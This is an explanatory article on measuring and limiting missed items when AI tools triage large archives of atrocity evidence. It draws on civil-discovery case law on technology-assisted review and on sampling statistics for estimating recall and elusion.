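# Validating AI triage of atrocity evidence: how to measure and limit missed items

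## What is AI triage of atrocity evidence, and what counts as a miss?

AI triage of atrocity evidence is the use of software to decide which items in a large collection people review first, later or never. The collections consist of documents, messages, photographs, videos and recordings that may relate to war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide. Investigators hold far more of this material than they can review, and they have begun to use software for part of the sorting. Impunity Watch's *Artificial Intelligence and Transitional Justice* maps more than 40 initiatives on four continents that use AI or related technology to deal with past atrocities, including by analysing evidence.

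Sorting software can send a reader a worthless item, which wastes a minute or two. It can also hold back an item that matters, which is called a miss. Misses tend to stay hidden because the people who could recognise the item never open it.

### Who holds the material

The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2018 to gather evidence and prepare files for courts elsewhere, holds a very large collection. According to the *Report of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar* (2026), the IIMM had collected and processed more than 28 million items from over 1,600 sources by 30 June 2026, including more than 91,100 items in the year to that date. Only 756 of the items are accounts taken from witnesses, in the form of statements and screening notes. The rest include photographs and video, social media posts, geospatial data,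 forensic material and financial records.

Its Syrian counterpart, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), is older and counts its holdings in a different unit. The UN General Assembly established it in December 2016, and in April 2026 its repository held 1,100 "evidence packages" (IIIM, 2026). The *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026) defines a package as one batch from one source, which may be the record of a single witness interview or an entire hard drive. The holdings of the two mechanisms therefore cannot be compared or added up, and the number of packages does not show how many pages there are to read.

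The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague collects evidence for the court's trials. In the Libya investigation, this evidence included interviews with many witnesses, open-source material, documents, forensic material and satellite imagery, according to the ICC's *Report on activities and programme performance of the International Criminal Court* (2025). Anyone can also send files to the prosecutor's office through an online platform called OTPLink. When the ICC launched the platform, Karim Khan, the former prosecutor, said that AI and machine learning would significantly reduce the time needed to review the submissions.

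National war crimes units bring many of the cases against individuals. Those in the European Union can pool material in a database at Eurojust, the EU agency through which prosecutors cooperate. In 2025 the database held over 10,000 evidence files from 17 countries, according to Eurojust's *Core international crimes*. Civil society groups and journalists hold their own archives, some of them much bigger. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC) and a partner team took about two months to preserve and digitise over 700,000 government documents, many from military and intelligence buildings around Damascus. SJAC (2025) has published samples. Reading files takes longer than scanning them, and the ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, and 25 other news organisations needed more than eight months to organise and analyse a leak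 of some 134,000 Syrian intelligence files, mostly in Arabic.

Very little of what these bodies collect reaches a court. In the year to June 2025, the IIMM (2025) shared just over 24,000 items about crimes against the Rohingya with courts and prosecutors, less than 0.1% of its holdings. The ICC's president told the UN General Assembly that the judges who convicted the Darfur militia leader Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman in 2025 had assessed 1,861 pieces of evidence and heard 74 witnesses (ICC, 2025).

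### The path of an item

In a hypothetical case, an investigating body receives a hard drive containing tens of thousands of scans. One shows an order to transfer detainees, typed in Arabic, signed by an officer and found at a military airport near Damascus. Staff register the drive and record who supplied it, how many copies exist and who may open them.

The head of the information systems teams at the Syria mechanism (IIIM) describes the next stages in Just Security's *Making Tech Work for Global Criminal Justice*. Optical character recognition turns the page image into searchable text, and machine translation then translates it into the investigators' language. Recordings are transcribed first, which the IIIM does with open-source AI systems on its own machines, without sending anything to a cloud provider. Staff can then load the translation into a document-review platform beside the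 original. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so a bad scan can cause errors in every later stage.

A triage tool scores each item by how likely it is to be relevant, and a person then reviews the item only if its score is high enough. The score can come from software that learns from examples people have marked as relevant or not, an approach civil litigators call technology-assisted review (TAR). It can also come from a language model that works from a written description of the case, or from a detector that looks for particular objects. The IIMM, for example, has built a platform that detects designated weapons and insignia across more than 5 million photos and videos.

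The Just Security article warns about the limits of such scores. Investigators who expect AI to go through 100,000 videos and identify the most "relevant" ones "will be disappointed", because the software cannot do the strategic thinking an investigation needs. The warning is fair, but it applies less to a tool told to find something specific, such as every image of one type of rocket launcher, than to one told to find whatever matters.

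Here, an item is relevant if a qualified investigator would want to see it for the investigation at hand, so its relevance can change from one investigation to the next. An archive of this kind serves many investigations, and the requests the IIIM had received by April 2026 concerned 371 distinct ones. The transfer order is useless to a prosecutor pursuing a member of the Islamic State but may be decisive for one pursuing the officer who signed it. Even within one investigation, an item can be relevant in different ways. Analysts at the IIMM ask whether it helps prove the underlying crime, the wider context that makes the crime an international one, or the link between the crime and an individual perpetrator. Evidence of that link is called linkage evidence.

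### Ordering, deferring and discarding

The effect of a low score on the transfer order depends on how the institution uses scores. If it uses them only to sort a queue, reviewers work from the highest score to the lowest. A wrongly low score might then delay the page from month one to month thirty, but somebody would still read it.

If the institution defers low-scoring items, reviewers stop at a cut-off and leave the rest until they have a reason to return. For example, the IIIM periodically searches its growing repository for material relevant to requests that remain open, and it worked on 179 separate requests in the year to January 2026. A page that nobody wanted one year may be relevant to a prosecutor's request the next. Until someone finds it, the page is a miss for every case that needed it, and it remains a miss for any case that closes first. The Myanmar image platform has a similar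 effect when investigators look only at its hits, because photographs in which it detects nothing stay in the repository and no one has a particular reason to open them.

Discarding an item means that nobody will review it for this matter. The file itself is usually kept, since these bodies exist to preserve evidence. The discard set (civil litigators also say "null set") consists of the items that a tool sets aside as not relevant and that nobody reviews. Deferring and discarding create misses by design, because whoever sets the cut-off accepts that some relevant items will fall below it in exchange for a manageable workload.

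Ordering items for review is safe only if someone finishes the queue. Suppose ten reviewers each get through 300 items a day, 220 days a year. They would need about 42 years to review 28 million items, even if no more arrived. If their funding ran out after three years, they would have reviewed the top 2 million, and the other 26 million would in effect have been discarded.

Funding does run out. The IIIM's regular budget has not increased since 2020, it has lost posts, and some of its language positions are vacant. In August 2026 the IIMM said it was "losing resources and capacity", according to JusticeInfo's *Myanmar escalating aerial attacks on civilians*. Abandoning a queue is in one respect worse than openly deciding to discard the rest. An institution that picks a cut-off knows where it is and can test what is below it, whereas if reading gradually stops, nobody has made a decision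 that anyone would think to check.

Public descriptions of these tools seldom make clear whether they order the review queue or filter items out of it. Khan's promise of less time spent on review could apply to either use.

### Four counts and what they measure

The basic measures of a review all come from four numbers. In the invented example below, a collection holds 100,000 items, and a tool sends 10,000 to human reviewers and discards the other 90,000.

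| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |
| Discard set | 900 | 89,100 | 90,000 |
| Whole collection | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence, also called richness, is the share of the whole collection that is relevant, here 2,000 of 100,000 items, or 2%. Precision is the share of items marked relevant that actually are, here 1,100 of 10,000, or 11%. Reviewers will notice the low precision, since about eight in nine of the items they open are irrelevant. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the review found. If the reviewers recognise every relevant item they see, recall is 1,100 of 2,000, or 55%. Elusion is the share of the discard set that is relevant, here 900 of 90,000, or 1%.

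An elusion of 1% sounds like a recall of 99%, and in this example recall is 55%. The two figures have different denominators. Subtracting elusion from 100% gives the share of the discard set that deserved to be there, and a discard set full of junk will always score well on that. Recall compares the 900 lost items with the 2,000 that existed. The relation between the measures is:

recall = 1 − (elusion × share of the collection discarded) ÷ prevalence

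With the numbers above, this is 1 − (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ 0.02 = 0.55.

In that formula, the same elusion can give very different recall depending on prevalence. Suppose elusion is still 1% and the discard set still holds 90,000 items, but only 1,000 items in the collection are relevant. The discard set contains 900 of them, so the review has found only 100, and recall is 10%. Choosing 10,000 items at random would be expected to do as well. If instead all 10,000 items sent to reviewers are relevant, recall is 10,000 out of 10,900, or about 92%, which is the highest possible for a tool that discards 90,000 items at 1% elusion. Readers can therefore tell very little about how much was missed from an elusion figure unless they also know the prevalence and the size of the discard set.

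This matters more for atrocity archives than for a collection where a third of the documents are relevant. The 24,000 items that the IIMM shared in a year suggest that the relevant items for a single matter can be very rare, although they don't measure prevalence, because they concern one group of victims and analysts choose what is worth sending. In a very large archive, even a tiny elusion rate can mean many missed items. If a tool discarded 25 million items with an elusion of 0.1%, the discard set would hold 25,000 relevant items, roughly as many as the IIMM shared about the Rohingya that year.

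The table also leaves out relevant items that became unreadable before the tool scored them, and it doesn't count relevant items as missed when reviewers overlook them. End-to-end recall covers the whole path from the collected material to what investigators finally see, so it cannot be higher than the recall of the scoring stage alone.

### Two kinds of grave miss

All these measures give items equal weight, although some matter far more than others in a criminal case. If a tool drops forty of fifty videos of the same air strike, recall for that strike is 20%, but the case may suffer little if the remaining ten show what happened. If it drops the one page with the signature, recall over the whole collection barely changes. The prosecutor can still prove that guards tortured the detainees but may be unable to prove who sent them there. The most serious miss of an incriminating item is usually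 of this kind, where nothing else in the archive proves the same fact.

A tool can also miss an exculpatory item, one that tends to show a suspect's innocence or reduce their guilt. For example, a duty roster might place the officer in another city on the day somebody signed the order in his name. Missing it could help convict the wrong man, and criminal prosecutors have duties to the defence regarding such material. The roster mentions no prisoners or violence, so a tool trained on examples of incriminating documents may well give it a low score.

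The four counts will show that loss only if the definition of "relevant" includes evidence that could help the defence. If "relevant" means "supports the charge", the roster counts as not relevant, and the tool can reach a recall of 100% even though the roster is unread in the discard set.

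## What makes a document review defensible in civil litigation?

During discovery in a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The side that holds the documents (the producing party) searches its own files and hands over what it finds. The side that asked for them (the requesting party) can't examine the discard set, and it has reason to worry about what it contains, because the documents it most wants are often ones its opponent would rather not find. Lawyers call a review defensible if the party that ran it can justify it to a judge when the other side complains. Since about 2012, that justification has increasingly involved estimates of recall.

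### The searchers who thought they had found 75%

The best-known evidence that lawyers need such estimates is an experiment that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985 as *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. Experienced lawyers and paralegals used keywords to search about 40,000 documents concerning an accident on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California, looking for those relevant to 51 separate requests. They read the results and refined their searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Their average recall was 20%, according to Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*.

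The mistake was easy to make because precision averaged 79%, so most of the documents the searchers opened were relevant. Together with average recall of about 20%, that figure implies that for every 1,000 relevant documents in the collection, the searchers retrieved about 250 documents, of which 200 were relevant. They did not see the other 800 relevant documents.

Later tests gave similar results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran yearly trials of legal search methods from 2006 to 2011. In the first three years, keyword searches averaged 57%, 22% and 24% recall. In a separate experiment from 2009, most participants thought they had found just over half of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

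Legal practice was slow to react. A 2007 survey by the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute whose guidelines American judges often cite, described checks based on statistical sampling as "relatively unknown" in typical reviews. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, suggests that lawyers rarely questioned manual review because they all understood it from experience, but asked for proof when a review used software whose workings nobody in the courtroom could follow. Lawyers therefore demanded measurements mainly for the new methods, although manual review had already failed a test.

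### How the software learns what to look for

The first commercial TAR systems, now known as TAR 1.0, stop learning before they score the whole collection. Lawyers label a set of training documents as relevant or not, and the software builds a classifier from the labels. They also label a random control set, which they keep out of the training. They compare the classifier's predictions for the control set with their own labels, and if the match is poor, they add training documents and retrain. When further training no longer improves the match, they freeze the classifier, score the whole collection and choose a cut-off score. Reviewers read the documents above it, and the rest become the discard set.

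A control set can give a direct estimate of recall if the team saves it for the end. A team that checks it after every round to decide whether to keep training is in effect fitting the classifier to that set. Ahmadia and colleagues say such teams commonly draw a fresh random sample for the final measurement.

In continuous active learning, or TAR 2.0, the software learns from each decision reviewers make, with no separate training stage. Reviewers usually start with a random or hand-picked batch. The software keeps rescoring the unread documents and normally puts the highest-scoring ones next in the queue. Relevant documents become scarcer as the review goes on, and when a batch yields few of them, the team stops and tests the unread documents. Grossman and Cormack, who hold the trademark on "Continuous Active Learning", described the method in 2020 as the industry standard. They also noted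 that nobody had independently evaluated the commercial versions.

The weakness of TAR 2.0 is that the software chooses which documents it gets feedback on. A type of document unlike anything the reviewers have marked relevant can score low throughout the review and so never reach a person who could correct the score. Some products add random documents to the queue for this reason, and Ahmadia and colleagues recommend sampling the low-ranked documents during the review.

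A large language model can start without labelled examples. Someone who knows the case writes a prompt describing what counts as relevant, in as much detail as a human review team would need, and the model classifies each document against it. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that the team first try the prompt on a small, varied sample and rewrite it where the model makes mistakes, then measure recall and precision on a random sample, typically of about 1,000 documents. They recommend running the model on the whole collection only if the results are acceptable. Whoever writes the prompt should not have seen the labelled test documents, because the prompt might then work well on those documents but poorly on others. The team may have to test again if the prompt, the model or the collection changes.

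With this procedure, a team learns how well the tool works before paying for the full review. But a sample of 1,000 documents is large enough only if relevant ones are fairly common. If 2% of the collection is relevant, the sample will contain only about 20 relevant documents.

### The legal test

Judges have assessed TAR under the ordinary rules of discovery. Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case". To decide what is proportional, a judge considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, and each side's resources and access to the information. The judge also considers how much the documents would help resolve the dispute and whether the burden of finding them outweighs the likely benefit. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies that, after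 a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes the response follows the rules and is not unreasonable given the stakes.

Neither rule mentions recall. Ahmadia and colleagues call it a misconception that a review is complete once recall reaches a fixed level such as 75% or 80%. They argue that the right level depends on the case and that recall is only an estimate. They also suggest that a producing party may be wise not to commit to a recall level before the review begins.

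That advice suits producing parties, and three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. But orders in three major cases support the article's account of the law.

### Da Silva Moore

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012) appears to be the first judicial opinion to approve computer-assisted review. Andrew Peck, the New York magistrate judge who wrote it, had already argued for the technology in a legal magazine. Five women were suing the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. The two sides agreed that MSL could use predictive software but disagreed about how to use it.

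MSL at first wanted to train the software, then review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck called this "a pig in a poke". Nobody could yet know how many important documents would rank below the 40,000th, and he held that proportionality depends on results as well as costs.

Under the plan he accepted, MSL's lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails, enough to estimate a percentage to within two points at 95% confidence. They added further training documents picked by judgement and the top hits from keyword searches, including about 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' keywords. Seven rounds of training would follow, and the lawyers would check at least 500 documents in each. Finally, they would read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents to see whether any were highly relevant. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every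 document its lawyers reviewed in this process, including irrelevant ones, unless it was privileged (for example, a confidential exchange with a lawyer).

The plaintiffs objected that MSL's lawyers had to certify their production as "complete". Peck answered that this word in Rule 26(g) applies to the initial disclosures each side must make unprompted, not to responses to document requests. He added that no lawyer could honestly certify a production from over three million emails as complete, whatever the search method. He held that the rules do not require perfection, and he thought software-assisted review was better than the available alternatives. He cited a 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack, among other research, as evidence.

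The plaintiffs made a stronger objection that the plan did not state how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before the review failed. They accused the court of "kicking the can down the road". Peck replied that such questions are better decided once the results are in. A single "hot" document among the discarded documents might mean retraining the software, while several relevant documents that added nothing new might not matter.

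He was right that the content of the missed documents matters as well as their number. But a random sample is a poor way to find rare hot documents. If three million discarded documents included 100 hot ones, a sample of 2,399 would have only about an 8% chance of including any of them.

### Broiler Chicken

Six years later, a court in Chicago specified the final test in much more detail when it set a validation procedure for an antitrust case against chicken producers. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert issued the procedure in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018). Maura Grossman, the co-author of the 2011 study, signed the order as special master, an expert the court appointed to manage such disputes.

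Once a producing party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it divides the collection into three groups. It draws 500 documents at random from those its reviewers marked relevant, 500 from those they marked not relevant, and 2,000 from those the software excluded from human review. It mixes the 3,000 documents, and a lawyer who knows the case labels them all without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone labelled it before.

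The results give an estimate of the number of relevant documents in each group. The invented collection of 100,000 items from the previous section shows how this works. The tool sent 10,000 items to reviewers, and 1,100 of these were relevant. Suppose now that the reviewers made mistakes, marking 1,000 items as relevant and 9,000 as not relevant, and that the expert's labels came out as follows:

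| Group | Size | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by reviewers | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 900 |
| Marked not relevant by reviewers | 9,000 | 500 | 11 | 198 |
| Never reviewed | 90,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 900 |

Each estimate is the size of the group multiplied by the relevant share of its sample. Estimated recall is the number of relevant documents found, divided by the number found plus the numbers missed in the other two groups:

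900 ÷ (900 + 198 + 900) = 45%

Recall was 55% with reviewers who recognised every relevant item. Human error accounts for the entire difference, and sampling only the unread documents cannot detect it.

According to the order, an estimate of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, though a review can be adequate with a lower estimate or inadequate with one in or above that range. The producing party must also hand over any relevant, non-privileged documents first found in the sample, so that the other side can judge their importance. If the samples suggest that many important and non-duplicative documents remain in the second and third groups, the review continues, and the party repeats the validation as needed. The special master settles disagreements, subject to the court.

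The procedure also applies to purely manual reviews, where it uses 500 documents from the group marked relevant and 2,500 from the group marked not relevant. This was notable because lawyers had long assumed that reading every document was good enough.

The test still has a large gap because it covers only the documents that remain after keyword searches or other filters, and it assumes that this remainder is adequate. If a keyword filter kept 70% of the relevant documents and the later review found 75% of those, end-to-end recall would be about 53%, yet the validation report would show 75%. Grossman and Cormack themselves later warned about this effect. They calculated that keywords, software and reviewers with 70% recall each would together find 34% of the relevant documents, and they advised against using keywords before TAR where cost allows.

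### Uber and Insulin Pricing

The Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) addressed that gap. Passengers were suing Uber over sexual assaults, and the court chose, clause by clause, between two drafts of a search protocol. It allowed Uber to apply keywords as well as TAR, but ordered the parties to confer on sampling that would establish an appropriate level of end-to-end recall, measured against the collection as it stood before any search terms, software or manual review.

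Uber planned to use Relativity's TAR 2.0 product. The court adopted the plaintiffs' rule that review could pause for validation only after at least two consecutive batches of the highest-ranked unread documents, totalling 1,000 or more documents, contained no more than 10% relevant documents. This threshold leaves a larger share of the relevant documents unread where they are rare. If 2% of an archive is relevant, a batch that is 10% relevant still has five times the archive's overall rate.

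Uber also had to disclose the numbers behind its recall estimate, and the plaintiffs won the right to label the non-privileged validation documents themselves without seeing Uber's labels. The plaintiffs had asked for a clause calling for talks on remedial action if estimated recall fell below 80%, or if the missed documents were novel or significant. Uber objected that the 80% benchmark was unreasonable. The court kept the clause but added that an estimate below 80%, or even below 70%, does not necessarily show that a review is inadequate. This wording closely follows the Broiler Chicken order.

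Another clause is directly relevant to archives full of photographs and scans. Text-based search can be "fundamentally ineffective" for images, video, some paper documents and some foreign-language material. Where it was, Uber had to have people review the documents it reasonably believed to be relevant, and could not filter them out using search terms or predictive coding that relies on text.

Douglas Forrest, the plaintiffs' expert in that dispute, describes what followed in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists. He says the final Uber protocol of May 2024 used the same three groups and sample sizes as Broiler Chicken, and that the court had rejected Uber's proposal to sample only the unread documents. According to the March order, however, Uber's own draft already promised figures for all three groups, and the parties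 argued mainly about how much the plaintiffs could see and check.

In the Insulin Pricing litigation in New Jersey, the court rejected a validation plan based only on the unread documents. The defendant, Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, was using TAR 2.0. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that the two sides disagreed about almost every stage, from training the model to the recall target. In the ruling it quotes, Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh was "reluctant to force a responding party to adopt validation metrics" chosen by its opponent. But Express Scripts still had to show that its method was reasonable, and on a limited record it had not done so. Singh was concerned that its plan would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations", and ordered it to follow the Broiler Chicken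 method.

The ruling does not require three-group sampling in other cases. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2024 order in litigation over social media addiction that required each party to take "reasonable steps" to validate its review but did not specify those steps. They still list sampling unread documents as one acceptable check for TAR 2.0.

### How much must a producing party show?

Producing parties usually rely on the sixth Sedona Principle, which holds that the party responding to a request is best placed to choose how to search its own files. Singh accepted this as a starting point, but the Uber court refused to write the principle into the protocol.

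Producing parties also worry about what they might reveal. American law gives some protection to material that lawyers prepare for a case, and a prompt for a language model may state their view of the case. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that lawyers might avoid useful tools if opponents could always obtain such material. They recommend disclosing the general workflow, the sampling method and the results with their margins of error. In their view, a party may try to protect its training decisions, prompts and detailed error analyses.

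Summary figures of this kind don't solve the requesting party's main problem, which is that the producing party's own lawyers decide which sampled documents count as relevant. If they define relevance too narrowly, they will count wrongly discarded documents as rightly discarded, and the recall estimate will rise. A requesting party that sees only the estimate cannot detect this. The Uber protocol let the plaintiffs check these decisions by labeling the same documents and taking any unresolved disagreement to the court.

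The two camps disagree less about sampling than about disclosure. Forrest wants separate samples from all three groups, while Ahmadia and colleagues generally prefer one random sample from the whole population. Either design can catch reviewers' mistakes as well as the software's. Ahmadia and colleagues add a step that the Broiler Chicken order lacks. After labelling the sample blind, the validators look at any original decisions that differ from their labels and may change those labels. Ahmadia and colleagues rightly want these changes logged. Each change can only bring a validator's label into line with the original decision, so it either removes a miss or adds a success, which raises the recall estimate.

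Almost everyone who writes about these questions has a stake in them. *Technology-Assisted Review for High Recall Retrieval* (2025), a tutorial at ICAIL, a conference on AI and law, describes the use of TAR in civil discovery as a multi-billion-dollar industry. Forrest works for a discovery services firm and has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both Uber and Insulin Pricing. Grossman is harder to place on one side because she signed the Broiler Chicken order as a neutral, then served as Uber's expert in 2024. The court agreed with her that TAR 2.0 needed no separate training stage, but accepted most of the plaintiffs' demands on validation.

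Judges still settle these disputes case by case. Sidley, a law firm, describes a July 2024 ruling in a suit against OpenAI, in which the parties disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion at all. One side also wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, while the other wanted 95% confidence with a margin of five. Estimating a simple percentage takes a sample of roughly 3,400 documents under the first standard and about 385 under the second.

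A court may refuse to change a review protocol if the request comes too close to the production deadline. In a separate case against Uber, the US Federal Trade Commission asked the court to raise the recall rate in Uber's protocol from 75% to 85%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample* (2026). Judge Hixson refused because Uber had only 11 days left to finish producing documents. But he saw merit in the agency's request for a random sample of the training documents that Uber had marked as not relevant.

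A party whose review proves indefensible may have to pay for the dispute. The plaintiffs in a group of cases against the pharmacy chain Walgreens used TAR. In August 2022, after producing fewer than 18,000 documents, they told the court that their production was "substantially complete". Walgreens challenged that claim. In September 2025, Judge Virginia Kendall found that a flawed TAR process had led to deficient productions (eDiscovery Today, *Deficient Productions*, 2026). She awarded Walgreens attorney's fees and costs but declined to impose sanctions on the other grounds it had raised.

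## What can a sample of the discarded items prove?

A recall estimate from a sample is uncertain because another random draw would have contained different items. When relevant items are rare, two random samples from the same archive can give estimates tens of percentage points apart. An investigating body that wants to leave the discarded items unread therefore needs to know how many of them could be relevant, given what the sample contained.

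*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reading flagged items alone can't show how many relevant items were discarded. Suppose two archives have identical flagged items, but nothing in the first archive's discard set is relevant and everything in the second's is. Someone who reads only flagged items sees the same thing in both. Any method that is safe for the second archive must therefore allow, in the first, that the whole discard set may be relevant. Reading more flagged items doesn't change this, so someone has to read some of the discarded items.

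### Drawing and reading the sample

Before drawing an elusion sample, the team freezes the tool, its settings and the cut-off score. It then lists every item below the cut-off, and a computer picks from the list so that each item has the same chance of selection. The first 1,500 files on a drive would not be an adequate sample, because neighbouring files often come from the same office or phone.

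The sample is then mixed with items from the other groups, and a qualified investigator labels them all blind, as in the Broiler Chicken order. An investigator who saw only discards would soon expect every item to be irrelevant. The calculations below assume that the investigator makes no mistakes.

Reviewers will be unable to label some items, such as a corrupted video or a letter in a language nobody on the team reads. Leaving these out would tilt the sample towards material that is easy to read, which the tool probably also handled better. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a guide to the company's review platform, describes a cautious alternative in which the software counts skipped documents as relevant when it estimates elusion.

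As with a control set, the team can use each sample for only one test, so it needs a fresh sample if it retrains the tool on the misses it finds. Even with fresh samples, repeated testing gives an inadequate tool more chances to pass. If such a tool has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the team reports only the best of five results, there is a 23% chance that it will report a pass.

### The rule of three

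Suppose the reader finds no relevant items among *n* discards. Elusion could still be above zero, and the useful question is how high it could be before a clean sample became surprising. If a share *q* of the discard set is relevant, each draw has a probability of 1 − *q* of being irrelevant, and all *n* draws are irrelevant with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that probability falls to 5%:

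(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *q* the logarithm of 1 − *q* is close to −*q*. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives *nq* ≈ 3, or:

q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, finding no relevant items in a sample of 300 discarded items puts elusion below about 1%, and finding none in a sample of 3,000 puts it below about 0.1%.

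The 95% means that if elusion were above the bound, fewer than 5% of random samples would be clean. It does not mean that elusion in this particular discard set has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Authors also divide the 5% differently. For a clean sample of 1,600, the formula above gives a bound of 0.19%, while Grossman and Cormack give 0.23% because they use a two-sided interval that allows a 2.5% error at each end.

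The same reasoning works when the sample contains *k* relevant items. The upper bound is then the highest elusion at which a sample of that size would contain *k* or fewer at least 5% of the time. Standard software calculates this bound from the binomial distribution, and statisticians call it exact because it needs no approximation. The more familiar "plus or minus" margin, based on the bell curve, fails badly here, giving an elusion of zero, plus or minus zero, for a clean sample. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) tested bell-curve intervals for recall and found that they often contain the true value less frequently than they should.

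The binomial formula also treats the draws as independent, although a real sample never includes the same item twice. This makes the upper bound for a clean sample slightly too high. The difference matters only when the sample is a large share of the discard set. In that case, the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the exact figure.

### A million items

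Suppose a tool flags 50,000 of 1,000,000 items. Investigators read all 50,000 and find 1,600 relevant ones. They then read a random sample of 1,500 from the 950,000 discarded items and find nothing relevant.

That looks like an excellent result, since the best single estimate of elusion is zero and the matching recall is 100%. But the upper bound on elusion is about 0.2%, and 0.2% of 950,000 is about 1,900 items. The lowest recall consistent with that bound is:

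1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 1,900) ≈ 46%

So the sample supports only the claim that recall is at least about 46%. The investigators may have found all the relevant items or missed more than half of them.

To support a claim of 95% recall, they would have to show that they had missed no more than 84 items, or fewer than one in 11,000 discards. This would take a clean sample of about 34,000 discards. The ten reviewers imagined earlier, who each read 300 items a day, would need about 11 days for the sample, compared with 17 days for all the flagged items.

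| Recall to support | Most items missed | Clean sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 75% | 533 | 5,300 |
| 90% | 177 | 16,000 |
| 95% | 84 | 34,000 |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid check must read a minimum number of discards on average, even if it uses the labels so far to choose each item. Suppose the check must have an error rate of 5% and must recognise a discard set with no misses at least 95% of the time. In this example, it would have to read at least 10,000 discards on average to support 95% recall.

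Reading 34,000 items does not guarantee a pass, because the sample must contain no relevant items. If the tool's true recall were 97%, the discard set would hold about 50 relevant items, and the chance that none turned up in the sample would be about one in six. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* shows that this is a general weakness. When the test requires at least 70% recall, a review is more likely to fail than pass unless its true recall is above 94%.

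A team can instead plan for a few misses. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* recommends working backwards from the recall target to the highest tolerable elusion. The team then chooses a sample large enough to keep the upper bound below that level even if the sample contains the expected number of misses. In the million-item example, a sample of 5,300 with no relevant items would support a claim of 75% recall, but a tool with a true recall of 90% would pass that test only 37% of the time. A sample of about 18,700 with up to five relevant items would support the same claim, and the same tool would pass about 86% of the time.

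### When the sample contains relevant items

With only 1,500 discards in the sample, each relevant item among them stands for about 630 in the discard set:

| Relevant items in sample | Best estimate of items missed | Best estimate of recall | Upper bound on items missed | Recall supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1,900 | 46% |
| 1 | 630 | 72% | 3,000 | 35% |
| 2 | 1,270 | 56% | 4,000 | 29% |
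| 3 | 1,900 | 46% | 4,900 | 25% |

Finding one relevant item in the sample, which might be a borderline call, lowers the best estimate by 28 points and the supported recall by 11. If a report gives only the best estimate, its result can therefore change sharply because of one judgment. This kind of reporting also favors small samples, which are less likely to include a miss. If the discard set held 630 relevant items, a sample of 1,500 would contain none of them 37% of the time, but a sample of 150 would contain none 90% of the time. Webber calls this a perverse incentive for people who evaluate their own work.

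Ahmadia and colleagues work through a case in which the sample does contain relevant items. They estimate from an initial random sample that 2% of 500,000 documents, or 10,000, are relevant. The review classifies 8,500 documents as relevant, and a sample of 1,500 from the other 491,500 contains 10 relevant ones. Elusion is therefore about 0.67%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.35% to 1.2%, which gives an estimated 3,290 missed documents, with a range of 1,720 to 5,900. If 3,290 of the estimated 10,000 relevant documents were missed, recall is 67%, with an interval from about 41% to 83%.

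The interval should be even wider, because their calculation treats the 10,000 as known when it is also an estimate from a sample. They don't give the size of that initial sample. If it also had 1,500 documents, 30 of them relevant, the true number of relevant documents could plausibly be anywhere from 6,800 to 14,200. Allowing for both sources of error lowers the bottom of the recall interval from 41% to about 33%.

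There is an easy way to avoid this problem, which is to count the relevant items the review found instead of estimating how many exist. e-Discovery Team's *Introducing “ei-Recall”* (2015), a post on a legal search blog, sets out the formula:

lowest recall = items found ÷ (items found + upper bound on items missed)

The calculation for the million items took the same form. In Ahmadia and colleagues' example, a recall of 67% implies that about 6,700 of the 8,500 documents were truly relevant. If reviewers had read all 8,500 and confirmed that number, the recall interval would have run from 53% to 80%, without reading any more of the discard set.

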